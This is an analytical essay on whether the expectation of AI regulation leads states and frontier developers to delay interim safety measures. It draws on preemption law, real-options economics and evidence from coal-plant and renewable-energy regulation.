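# Expected regulation and the delay of interim AI safety measures

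## What would it mean for an expected rule to freeze interim measures?

In March 2026 the Florida Senate voted 35 to 2 for a bill that would let parents control their children's use of AI chatbots (WUSF, 2026). The state House never voted on the bill, and in April it rejected a second attempt. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, said that the federal government should handle AI and that he expected Congress to do so "soon" (WGCU, *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures*, 2026).

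Governments and companies often learn that a safety rule is likely long before they learn what it will require. In the meantime, a state can pass its own statute and a company can adopt its own testing policy, or they can wait. The worry is that expecting the rule may lead them to wait, leaving people less safe until it is adopted than if no rule had been expected.

A *binding framework* is a law, regulation or treaty with enforceable duties, as opposed to guidance or a voluntary pledge. An *interim measure* is a safety rule or practice that a government or company adopts before the expected framework applies. A *freeze* occurs when someone postpones, weakens or drops an interim measure because they expect a binding framework later. Freezes are hard to identify mainly because it is difficult to show that this expectation caused the decision.

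Postponing a measure changes its date but not its content, as when a company that planned to hire outside testers in the spring waits until the regulator publishes a testing standard. Weakening a measure keeps the date but removes some of the content. In 2026, for example, a Tennessee state senator supported an amendment to his own bill that removed its rules for the largest AI models, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. This counts as weakening whatever the cause was. Dropping a measure ends it. In practice, postponing can be hard to distinguish from dropping, since few people announce that they have given up, and a measure postponed until a law arrives has in effect been dropped if the law never does. One workable test is whether the actor has kept anything that would bring the measure back, such as a new date, a budget line or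 a trigger written into the text.

The companies that matter most here are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53, a 2025 California statute on catastrophic risks from AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The typical interim measure for such a company is a published safety policy, which sets out how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them.

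### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Whether a state has reason to wait depends partly on how a federal law would affect the state's own laws. *Preemption* is the displacement of state or local law by federal law (a state can also preempt the laws of its towns). The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which ones it displaces. A federal law can also preempt state law implicitly, and *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes two ways this happens. Federal regulation may be so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate in the same field. Or a state law may conflict with a federal one, because nobody can comply with both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. So a state legislator who reads a federal draft cannot always tell from its wording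 which state laws would survive.

Federal law can set a *floor*, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a *ceiling*, which forbids them to. *Preemption* (Mermin 2009), a guide for public health workers, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. States may not set weaker pollution standards than the federal one, but they may set stricter ones, and they have. The federal pesticide statute sets a ceiling on labels, so a state could not require the word "poison" in red letters unless the federal regulator required exactly the same. Mermin concedes that the term "ceiling" is a little misleading, because such a law also rules out weaker state requirements.

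A state deciding whether to legislate early has little to lose if it expects a federal floor, since a strict law will survive and a lax one will only need strengthening. If it expects a ceiling, its law may become void the day the federal one takes effect, after the legislature has spent a session on it and companies have spent money complying. Some bills would override only certain kinds of state law. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June 2026 a three-year bar on state rules aimed at the development of AI models, which would leave alone state laws on the use of AI and laws of general application. That bill gave states a reason to delay rules on how companies train models, but much less reason to delay rules on how schools use chatbots.

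The related European term is *harmonisation*, which means replacing differing national rules with one common rule. Similarly, a member state may go further than the common rule under minimum harmonisation but not under full harmonisation.

### Five causes that look alike

It is hard to tell from the outside why a bill was shelved or why a company never published a safety policy. There are at least five possible explanations.

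The actor may be waiting for information. If a company builds a testing programme around its own metrics and then finds that the regulator wants different ones, it has spent money it cannot recover. Economists call the gain from holding off the option value of waiting. A legislator who is waiting to learn what the federal rule will require may be frozen by the expected rule, but one who wants to know how dangerous the technology is would wait even if Congress had no plans to regulate it, out of ordinary caution or reluctance.

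An interim measure may be missing because the law already forbids it. For decades a federal statute barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, which is enough to explain why they did not, whatever future rules they expected. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) examines how state laws that stop towns from restricting smoking affect the share of indoor workers covered by a smoke-free policy. Legal bars like these are relevant to freezes only when lawmakers impose them to prevent conflicts with a framework they are still preparing.

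State AI laws can still take effect while a federal bar on them is only a prospect. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. Mermin lists executive orders among the instruments that can preempt, but according to WGCU, this one set up a process for challenging state laws and did not displace any. Displacing state laws generally takes an act of Congress, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency rules for AI across countries. New York's governor signed an AI law that same month, and a comparable California law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026.

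The order did contain a threat, which is a separate cause of delay from an expected rule. States whose laws the administration judged "onerous" could face federal lawsuits or lose money for high-speed internet. In Missouri, MultiState reports, opponents of an AI liability bill could point to $900 million in such funds. By late May 2026 the Justice Department had set up its litigation task force, but the Commerce Department had not finished evaluating state laws, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). A threat can deter legislators even before the government is ready to carry it out. But a legislator who gives way to it is responding to a penalty, and would do the same if no federal AI law were coming. That is not a freeze in the strict sense, although newspapers will tend to report it as deference to Washington.

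Political effort may have moved to the higher level. Campaigners have limited time and money, and Mermin observes that some public health professionals would rather fight one federal battle than 50 state ones. Once a federal bill is moving, lobbyists who would have worked in a state capital go to Washington instead. The state measure then lapses because too few people are pushing for it, even though nobody decided against it. This cause is hard to document because there may be no vote or speech to cite.

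The actor may also hold back because it expects a rule that would put it at a disadvantage for having acted early. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and one voluntarily cuts to 80. A later rule orders every factory to cut by 25 percent from its level in the year before the rule. The factory that acted early must now get down to 60, while the other only has to reach 75. The early mover has also already made its cheapest cuts, so further reductions will cost it more.

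Something similar could happen in AI. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with a safety policy that it writes itself, and to publish a justification within 30 days if it materially changes that policy. The more a company has promised when such a law takes effect, the more promises it could break, and the more visible any retreat would be. A company that foresaw this would have a reason to promise less. Determining whether any company has reasoned this way would require evidence beyond the text of the statute.

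These causes should be distinguished because they have different remedies. An early draft of the rule would help the company that is waiting to learn which tests to run, but not a state that fears losing its broadband funding.

### When the prospect of a rule speeds things up

An expected rule can also prompt companies to act early. The 2026 article *Ruling by bullying* treats the threat of regulation as a way of governing internet companies. Officials can apply it through verbal pressure alone or through steps towards an actual rule, such as hearings, white papers and formal letters, and the article takes such steps as a sign that the officials are committed. A threatened company may change its conduct because it wants to persuade officials that they need no law, hopes that the law will copy its existing practices, or just wants to spread the cost of complying over more years. K&L Gates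 gave its clients advice of this last sort in May 2026, when the White House was considering a clearance process for frontier models, telling them to plan for it "now, not after the rules are final".

States can also have a motive to hurry. The same firm notes that Congress often borrows from state laws, so a state that wants a say in the federal law benefits from passing its own first.

When the California legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety policies. They may have done so because they expected a law, or because they were worried about their models or their reputations, and the finding doesn't favor any of these explanations. The legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, which was its case for making the practice compulsory.

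An expected rule can hasten some safety measures and delay others within the same company. If every plausible version of the rule requires records of safety tests, but the versions differ on who must audit those records, the company might start keeping records now and put off hiring an auditor. It is therefore more useful to ask which measures the expectation delays than whether it delays safety work overall.

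### How to tell a freeze from an ordinary failure

A bill that died while Congress was debating a federal law might have died anyway, as most bills do. Suppose that in a year with no federal law in prospect, state legislators introduce 100 AI bills and pass 20. The next year a federal law looks likely, and they pass 15 of 100 similar bills. A reporter could connect the federal debate to all 85 bills that died that year, but the expectation of a federal law accounts for a net loss of only five. It may have prevented five bills from passing and helped none, or prevented twelve and helped seven pass that would otherwise have died.

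No such calculation is possible for a single bill, so we have to judge what would have happened otherwise. In Florida, the House sent the AI bill to four committees, which Around Osceola's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation* describes as historically a bad sign. News From The States describes the House under Perez as staunchly opposed to most of the governor's ideas. Given these obstacles, the bill might have failed regardless of Congress.

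Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to find, but they are also easy to give. A politician takes less risk by saying "Leave it to Congress" than by saying "I oppose this child-safety bill". Politicians may also give several reasons at once. Perez told reporters that AI was a federal matter and then immediately said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech", as quoted in ClickOrlando's *‘Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights’ frozen in Florida House* (2026). The second objection would apply even if Congress never took up AI. A stated reason deserves more weight when the speaker names the particular provision they are waiting for, or when the reason appears in an internal document not written for the public.

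The timing of a drop in activity gives a partial check on whether the expected rule caused it. If it did, activity should fall only after the rule becomes likely, and should recover somewhat whenever the rule looks less likely. But one event can change several things at once. The December 2025 order both raised the prospect of a national standard and threatened the states' funding, so either could explain a drop in state activity after that date.

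A better test would use a comparison group, ideally measures that the expected rule would not affect. PoliSciData's *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules* summarises a tobacco policy study with a similar design. In that study, companies' claims before international tribunals delayed the two anti-smoking rules they challenged but had no effect on related rules they did not challenge. The cause there was litigation, but the same method can be used for expected rules. For the Obernolte–Trahan bill, one could compare state bills on model development, which it would displace, with state bills on the use of AI, which it would leave in place, in the same legislatures before and after June 2026. Bills on model development may always have been harder to pass, so only a gap that widened after the federal bill appeared would count as evidence.

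Comparing one state with another gives weaker evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in March that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI bills while the White House pressed for a national standard. California and New York, both led by Democrats, had already passed theirs. An expected federal law might explain the contrast, but loyalty to a Republican president would explain it too.

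The clearest sign would be action that resumes once the expectation fades. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the new speaker of Florida's House, Sam Garrison, called for urgency on AI after the House had deferred to the federal government for two years. Garrison had shared Perez's hope for a federal law in April, so the change of speaker doesn't fully explain the shift. But according to *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (Focal News, 2026), his November speech dwelt on AI systems that might soon improve themselves beyond human control. That sounds like a new view of the danger at least as much as a loss of faith in Congress.

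If legislative activity does not recover, the reason is harder to determine. There may never have been a freeze, or the sponsors may have moved on while they waited, making the postponement permanent. Resumption is most informative when only one possible cause goes away. If Congress gave up on a federal AI law but the threat to broadband funds remained, only the states that had been waiting for Congress, and not those that feared losing the funds, should start legislating again.

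## When does a firm gain by waiting for a rule?

A company that expects a safety rule next year can put a safeguard in place now or wait until the regulator publishes the text. Economists have worked out when waiting is the better choice, though mostly for investments such as factories, oil fields and blocks of flats. Waiting is better only if the spending is a *sunk cost*, meaning that the company cannot recover it if the decision proves wrong, and the company is free to spend the money later instead.

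### The value of waiting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, an expected income of $100 a year starting today is worth $1,100, so a firm that builds now can expect to gain $300.

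Building now is profitable, but the firm gains more on average by waiting a year and building only if the price rises. There is a 50% chance that it rises, in which case the firm would pay $800 for a factory worth $1,650. Otherwise it would build nothing. The average gain from waiting is $425 next year, which is worth $386 today, or $86 more than the gain from building now.

The firm gains by waiting only if it can postpone the decision and cannot recover the full cost of the factory. If it had to build today or never, it would build and take the $300. If it could return the factory for the full $800 after a fall in price, building now would be worth $414, because it would collect a year's income and still avoid the bad outcome. Pindyck also calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, since the income lost by waiting would outweigh the value of what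 it might learn.

The margin a firm should insist on can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982; journal version 1986), McDonald and Siegel assume that a project's value changes at random and calculate how high it must rise before the firm should pay a fixed cost F. If the value has no upward or downward trend, the threshold is F × ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) = r, r is the interest rate, and σ² is the yearly variance of the project's value. With r at 0.02 and σ² at 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 percent a year), ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

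Not all safety measures are as irreversible as the widget factory. Much of the cost of testing an AI model is staff time, and a company can assign the same people to different tests next year. But a certificate under one standard may be worth nothing if the regulator chooses another. Pindyck notes that even spending on staff is partly sunk, because hiring, training and firing are expensive.

### Why only the bad news counts

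Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule of thumb for this decision. A firm should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

The size of the possible good news doesn't affect whether a firm gains by waiting. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) cites Bernanke's 1983 statement that, given the current return, willingness to invest depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. A firm that builds now and a firm that waits for good news will both own a factory once the good news comes, so a higher good price benefits both equally. In Pindyck's example, raising the good price from $150 to $200 adds $250 to the value of either strategy, so waiting is still worth $86 more than building now. Lowering the bad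 price from $50 to $40 increases that difference to $136.

Maoz concludes that a rule which binds only when a firm is already making very high profits lowers the value of a project but does not change when the firm should start, because the firm would have started before profits got that high. Dixit and Pindyck had identified one case, a ceiling on prices, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

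The firm must also expect to learn more soon. Bernanke points out that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision, because the firm would learn nothing by waiting. A law that legislators have debated for ten years, with no vote expected soon, should therefore cause less delay than a draft whose final text is due in March.

Bernanke's main illustration is an economy that imports energy. Investors there can build energy-hungry machines or energy-saving ones, and a cartel of energy exporters has just formed. At first they doubt the cartel will last, and they keep building energy-hungry machines. If it survives for a while, they may come to think that either kind of machine could turn out to be the wrong one. They then build nothing, even though both kinds would earn a positive return. Once the cartel looks permanent, they put everything they have saved into energy-saving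 machines. The pause lasts longer when the profits of the two machines differ more. A regulator choosing between two testing standards could cause a similar pause, which should be longest where a programme built for one standard is least useful under the other.

### A threshold for early action

The same reasoning gives an exact condition for when a company gains by delaying a safety measure. Suppose the measure costs 100, and a rule will require it next year. A company that adopts it now gains a private benefit b in the year before the rule applies, perhaps from fewer accidents or from customers who want reassurance. With probability p, the rule will require a different design, and the company will have to spend a share s of the cost again. The interest rate is r, and b is in today's money.

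Acting now costs 100 − b today, plus an expected 100ps next year. Waiting costs 100 next year. Discounting next year's amounts, the company does better by acting now if

100 − b + 100ps/(1 + r) < 100/(1 + r),

which rearranges to

b > 100(r + ps)/(1 + r).

Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent. If the company already knows the design, p is 0 and the threshold is 10/1.1, or 9.1, which is only the interest it would save by paying a year later. If there is an even chance of a different design and the company would have to redo all the work (p = 0.5, s = 1), the threshold is 60/1.1, or 54.5. About 45 of this comes from Bernanke's product, the chance of a mistake times its size. If the company would have to redo only a fifth of the work (s = 0.2), the threshold falls to 20/1.1, or 18.2.

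A company has some control over s, which is lower if it starts with the parts that any likely rule would require.

Now suppose the rule has only an even chance of coming, and the measure's benefit ends after the first year, so the company would have no further use for it without a rule. The expected cost of waiting falls to 50/1.1, because half the time the company never has to pay. Acting now still costs 100 − b for certain, plus an expected 25/1.1 for redoing the work. The company should act only if b exceeds 100 + 25/1.1 − 50/1.1, which is 77.3, compared with 54.5 when the rule was certain to come.

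These thresholds compare one kind of expected rule with another. To tell whether an expected rule causes a freeze, we must compare it with no expected rule, and the answer depends on how long the benefit lasts. If nobody expected a rule, a measure useful for a single year would need a b above 100. Expecting the uncertain rule lowers that to 77.3, since the company may have to buy the measure anyway. The expectation therefore makes early action more likely here, although a certain rule of known design would increase the likelihood far more.

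The result differs for a measure that would yield b every year, with or without a rule. The company would adopt it once b exceeded 9.1 if it expected no rule, or if it was certain of a rule and knew its design. An even chance of a rule, with an even chance that it requires a wholly different design, raises the threshold to 100(0.1 + 0.25)/1.1, or 31.8. If the rule is certain but there is still an even chance that it requires a different design, the threshold is 54.5. A company for which b is 30 would adopt the measure if it expected no rule, but it waits in both of these cases. This delay comes from doubt about what the rule will require, and it affects measures that the company would have wanted for its own reasons. Doubt about whether the rule will come adds to the delay mainly when the company wants the measure almost entirely for compliance.

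The quantity b includes only what the company itself gains. If b is 30 and the measure would also spare other people harm worth 500, the company still waits, but a government deciding whether to tolerate the delay would have to count the 500.

Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, proves a more general result for taxes. A firm in Stokey's model knows when a tax reform will take effect, but not what the new rate will be. Its best response always includes a period in which it holds back both cash and projects it could spend the cash on. This period is short if the uncertainty is small, and it does not begin immediately if the reform is far off. A firm that knows the new rate in advance typically has no such period. Koussis and Silaghi, in *Optimal timing and scale of green technology*, find a related contrast in a model of when a firm installs cleaner equipment. Regulatory goals speed up the investment,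 while more volatile demand may delay it.

Once the government announces the rate, the firm in Stokey's model carries out the projects it had postponed, and investment temporarily booms. A burst of safety spending soon after a regulator publishes its final text would therefore be consistent with a freeze, but equally consistent with companies never having intended to act until the law required it. Spending on measures the text does not require would be better evidence of a freeze, since compliance could not explain it.

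### When firms do better by moving first

Stokey's result holds only if nobody else can take the firm's projects while it waits. If several investors could carry out the same project, they would race for it, and any that delayed could lose it. McDonald and Siegel model a similar risk by letting a project's value drop to zero at a random moment, as might happen when a rival brings out a better product. The firm should wait for a smaller margin when such a drop is more likely.

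Property developers seem to behave this way. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2006), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, examined 1,214 condominium developments in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. An increase of one standard deviation in the volatility of returns cut the probability of building by 13 percent, about as much as a 9 percent fall in real prices would have. Where a project had more potential competitors nearby, risks specific to that project no longer made building less likely.

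This is only limited reassurance about expected rules, because a rule normally affects a whole industry, and competition does not remove the reason to wait when all firms face the same uncertainty. New entrants compete away much of the gain in good times, but firms that have already invested are stuck with their losses in bad times. Competition also pushes firms to act sooner only on things that win customers. An AI company may lose a hospital contract to a rival with better safety tests, but if its customers don't ask about safety, competition is more likely to lead it to spend its money elsewhere.

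An early investment can also give a firm the chance to make a larger one later. Folta and O'Brien (2002), in *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options*, call this the option to grow and contrast it with the option to defer. Both become more valuable as uncertainty rises. But deferring can save a firm at most the sunk cost of entering, while the gains from a foothold in a new industry have no such limit, so the option to grow may be worth more when uncertainty is very high. They compared about 11,000 cases in which established firms entered a new industry between 1981 and 1999 with about 60,000 in which firms stayed out. More uncertainty discouraged entry over roughly 93 percent of its range and encouraged it above that. The turning point was at a lower level of uncertainty in fast-growing industries and a higher level in those that required more irreversible investment.

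A company that learns early how to test AI systems might likewise be able to sell testing as a service, or to meet stricter rules more cheaply than its rivals. Folta and O'Brien's figures suggest that these possible gains outweigh the reasons for caution only in unusually uncertain industries. Frontier AI may well be such an industry, though their data cover entry into existing industries, not spending on safety.

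Some information arrives only if the firm acts. Crouzet and Eberly, in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a preliminary paper, give the example of a drug company, which cannot find out whether a drug works by waiting and has to run the trials. In the model they use, which Pindyck devised in 1993, greater uncertainty of this type makes a firm more willing to start, because it can stop if the early results are poor. They offer this as one reason why American spending on research follows the business cycle less closely than spending on equipment and buildings. (Other economists have explained the pattern by the cost of adjusting research budgets.)

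AI safety involves both types of uncertainty. A developer that does nothing will still learn which test the regulator prefers, so it has a reason to wait. But it won't learn whether a test detects dangerous behaviour until somebody runs the test. An expected rule should therefore delay the adoption of a finished procedure more than it delays research into which procedures work.

Finally, some measures take a long time to build. Economists disagree about how such lags affect investment in general. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, reports that Majd and Pindyck (1987) found that construction time delays investment. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996), Jeon also reports, found that uncertainty can speed up investment when projects take time, provided the firm can abandon them if conditions turn bad. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* modifies the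 Bar-Ilan and Strange model and concludes that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short but can encourage it when the lag is long.

Jeon's own model concerns a regulation that temporarily keeps a product off the market, such as the lack of legal approval for driverless taxis. A firm that could build the product instantly would never invest before the regulator lifted the ban. A firm that needs several years may do best to start during the ban, to be ready when it ends. If the firm knows how long development and the ban will each last, and the ban is shorter, the ban does not affect its decision.

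Legal deadlines create a similar pressure. Suppose the measure in the worked example takes a year to build, so it yields nothing this year and b is 0. A company that is not ready when the rule takes effect pays a penalty f for the year it spends catching up. If the company knows what design the rule will require, it should start now if f exceeds 10. If there is an even chance that the rule will require a wholly different design, starting early avoids the penalty only half the time, so f has to exceed 120 to justify it. A deadline therefore gives companies only a weak reason to start early when the regulator has fixed the date but not the content of the rule.

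### Acting early to prevent or shape a rule

So far the company has taken the rule as given, but companies can also try to change it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; journal version 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model pollution control as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they cannot reverse the choice. Consumers observe the cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organising to demand a rule. If they do, both sides lobby, and the result determines how much more the firms must cut. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

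Firms can prevent the rule by cutting just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to campaign for it. The size of the cut depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If it is very hard, they pose no threat and the firms cut nothing. As organising gets easier, the firms have to cut more. Eventually, keeping consumers out of politics may cost the firms more than it is worth, and they would rather let the rule come and lobby over its terms.

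Irreversibility, which gives a firm a reason to wait in Pindyck's example, is an advantage here because consumers have less reason to stop pressing for a rule if firms can undo their pollution cuts the following month. An AI developer that publishes a safety policy it can rewrite at will has made a much weaker commitment than a company that builds a cleaner plant.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the United States did not then regulate. Releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Since nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, they used the share of each state's population that belonged to two conservation groups as a proxy. States with higher membership had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after adjusting for the possibility that pollution affects who joins. This is consistent with firms acting to avoid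 a rule, but membership may also be correlated with other kinds of pressure on firms. In 1989 the federal government began publishing figures on toxic releases, and firms may have feared the embarrassment as much as any future law.

Firms acting together can prevent a rule in more circumstances than firms acting separately. Suppose every firm expects to pay 100 next year under a certain rule, and a joint voluntary programme costing each firm 40 today would halve the chance of the rule. At a 10% discount rate, the programme saves each firm an expected 45.5, so it is worth the cost even if the measures themselves bring no private benefit. But a firm that stays out while the others join saves the same 45.5 without spending the 40. Maxwell and colleagues find that some voluntary action can occur despite this incentive to stay out, because each firm may realise that the effort will fail without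 it.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which companies' fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

It is less clear whether the public gains from such a bargain. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public does gain under certain assumptions about lobbying, because consumers stop lobbying for a rule only when the voluntary cuts leave them better off. But the consumers in the model can see exactly how much the firms have cut. Outsiders find it much harder to judge how well an AI company has tested a model, and they might accept a programme that achieves very little.

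For a company that hopes the regulator will copy its design, acting early also lowers p, the chance of a different design in the worked example. If adopting the measure now reduced p from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold would drop from 54.5 to 30/1.1, or 27.3. A large company whose methods officials already know is more likely to achieve this than a small one, so the same draft rule could lead the largest developers to act and the smaller ones to wait.

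A firm has reason to try to prevent a rule only while it is uncertain whether the rule will pass. Once legislators have the votes, a voluntary programme cannot stop them, and if the threat of a rule disappears, there is nothing left to prevent. This uncertainty can therefore lead a firm to postpone spending on compliance while its trade association spends more on a voluntary code.

### The baseline problem

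A rule that measures progress against a company's own past gives the company a reason to wait, even if it knows exactly what the rule will require. In the earlier example of two factories under a 25 percent rule, the factory that had already cut from 100 tonnes to 80 must cut another 20, for a total of 40, while the other cuts only 25. The early mover's voluntary cut of 20 tonnes reduced its later obligation by only 5.

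Mild rules of this type penalise early action the most. Under an order to cut pollution by 10 percent, the early mover would have to get down to 72 tonnes while the other firm could emit 90, so its voluntary cut of 20 tonnes would have reduced its permitted pollution by 18 tonnes. A uniform limit has the opposite effect. If every firm were limited to 75 tonnes, the early mover would have only 5 tonnes left to cut, while the other firm would have 25.

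Governments create the same incentive when they hand out free pollution permits in proportion to past emissions. A firm that expects this has a reason to postpone its cuts, and even to pollute more than usual in the year that will serve as the baseline.

Suppose the company knows the design, but acting now adds a penalty of 30 to the cost of next year's obligation. The threshold rises from 9.1 to 40/1.1, or 36.4, even without uncertainty.

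Maxwell and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem that arises through politics. If firms make voluntary cuts and consumers demand a rule anyway, the cuts weaken the resulting rule, but by less than their own amount. The firms therefore cut more in total than if they had made no voluntary cuts. A firm that doubts its voluntary cuts will prevent the rule has to take this possible increase into account when deciding whether to make them.

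Publishing a draft early would shorten the wait if firms are unsure how the rule will be designed, but could lengthen it if they are waiting because of the baseline, since they would learn for certain that early action will count against them. The choice of baseline year matters more than early publication. If that year is over before firms first hear of the rule, they can't change their baseline, so it gives them no reason to delay.

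A comparable rule for frontier developers would forbid each company from dropping any safeguard it had in place on a given date. The most careful companies would then have the heaviest obligations. Before that date, a company planning a new safeguard could remain free to drop it later by waiting until the date had passed to introduce it.

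## What did firms do while environmental rules were uncertain?

In theory, an expected rule can delay a safety measure or hasten it. Environmental regulation is useful for studying which happens in practice, because power companies and factories have long had to plan around rules that a court or a new president might overturn, and American regulators record emissions from nearly every coal-fired power plant.

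### Coal plants waiting for a court

In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered power plants in 28 eastern states. Coal plants already had to hand in one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. From January 2010, plants in the covered states would have to hand in two per ton. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the covered area, argued in court that the rule should not include them because their pollution did not significantly affect air quality in other states. Until the court ruled in December 2008, coal plants in these three states did not know whether the stricter terms would apply to them.

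*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) used this lawsuit to compare plants that faced different degrees of uncertainty in the same years. Of the 1,161 coal-burning units in the data, 81 were in the three states, 880 were elsewhere in the covered area and 200 were outside it. A plant could cut emissions by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, or by burning coal with less sulphur. At the price Dorsey assumes, a scrubber for a 500-megawatt plant costs about $160 million, which the owner cannot recover, whereas coal contracts usually last a year.

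Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to install one by 2009 than other covered units. Their operators seem to have bought cleaner coal instead, although this result is not statistically significant once Dorsey controls for fixed differences between plants. The cleaner coal did not make up for the missing scrubbers. Compared with plants outside the rule, covered plants elsewhere cut their emissions by about 0.14 pounds more per million British thermal units of fuel, while plants in the three states cut theirs by only about 0.01 pounds more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

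Plants that might escape the rule did less to cut pollution than plants that expected it to apply, but no less than plants that expected no rule at all. Because of the lawsuit, the public lost the early cuts that a secure rule would have brought. A freeze in the strict sense would mean that these plants polluted more than they would have if the EPA had never announced the rule, and there is no evidence of that in the data.

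In the rest of the covered area, plants cut emissions several years earlier because they expected the rule. The EPA let permits issued before 2010 keep their full value afterwards, so a plant that cut its emissions early could save or sell its spare permits. This is the opposite of the baseline problem, where early action counts against a company.

The court kept Florida and Texas in the programme and released Minnesota. In 2010, plants in Florida and Texas became more likely than other covered plants to install scrubbers, which is about when one would expect given that installation takes one to two years. None of the nine Minnesota units that still lacked a scrubber installed one in 2010 or 2011. This pattern is consistent with the burst of postponed investment in Stokey's model, but it could also arise if companies placed no value on waiting. Besides creating uncertainty, the lawsuit made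 the rule less likely to apply. A company that multiplied the benefit of a scrubber by this lower probability would also have held off, then bought one after losing in court. Dorsey's results therefore show that doubt about a rule delays spending on compliance, but they don't show how much of the delay comes from the option value of waiting.

The sample is also small, since only 54 units in the three states lacked a scrubber in 2004. Units in those states were cleaner to begin with and had less to cut. When Dorsey matched them with similar units elsewhere, the gap in emissions narrowed from 0.13 pounds to between 0.09 and 0.12. The gap also remained when Dorsey looked only at companies with plants both in the three states and elsewhere, so differences in management probably don't explain it.

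The estimated cost of the delay changed much more between versions of the paper. Dorsey put it at $386 million in a January 2017 draft and $252 million in April. In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), it is $124 million, and the plants facing uncertain rules cut pollution by 13 percent less.

The lawsuit had a larger effect on plants that sold their power at market prices. The gap in emissions was about 0.24 pounds for those plants, compared with about 0.07 pounds where a state commission set the price of electricity. This is probably because such commissions often let owners recover the cost of new equipment from their customers, so the owners had less reason to put off buying equipment that might prove unnecessary.

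### Renewable energy where states had changed course

Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied rules that already existed but might not last. Many US states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Some of these states had also passed laws opening their electricity markets to competition and then repealed them. Fabrizio treated a past repeal as a sign that investors would doubt the state's other energy policies, and found that companies built less renewable capacity in states with a repeal.

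*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio 2011), which presents the research at an earlier stage, shows that the gap was large in data from 1990 to 2010. In states with no repeal, average new renewable capacity rose from 28 megawatts a year before the requirement to 204 afterwards. In states with a repeal, it rose from 45 to 108. Only eight states had repealed their laws, though, and they may have differed in other ways that mattered to investors. Fabrizio got similar results after predicting repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect the utility commissioners.

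Fabrizio also separated unmet demand created by a state's own requirement from unmet demand in the surrounding region. A history of repeal almost eliminated the response to the state's own demand but made no detectable difference to the response to regional demand. A wind farm that can sell to several states loses less if one of them repeals its requirement.

There is similar evidence from before these requirements became common. *Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty* examined American power plant investment from 1996 to 2000, when companies did not know whether lawmakers would restructure the industry. It found a pattern consistent with companies delaying investment.

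Doubt about whether a policy will last can also make investors hurry. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, found that developers of American wind farms invested sooner when a policy supporting them was due to expire, presumably to qualify while the support lasted. By hurrying, they missed out on better turbines that arrived later. Chen estimates that a lapse in the policy lowered the perceived chance of renewal to 30 percent, and that removing the uncertainty would have been worth $5.9 billion to society.

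### Firms that acted anyway

*Waiting or Acting*, a paper by Wang in *Management Science*, found that polluting American firms filed more patents for green technology when climate policy became less certain. Wang measured uncertainty with an index of how often eight newspapers mentioned uncertainty together with climate and regulation between 2000 and 2020. Something else, such as the state of the economy, could affect both the index and the patents. Wang therefore used political polarisation in House of Representatives votes on environmental issues two years earlier as an instrument, a variable that should affect patents only through its effect on uncertainty.

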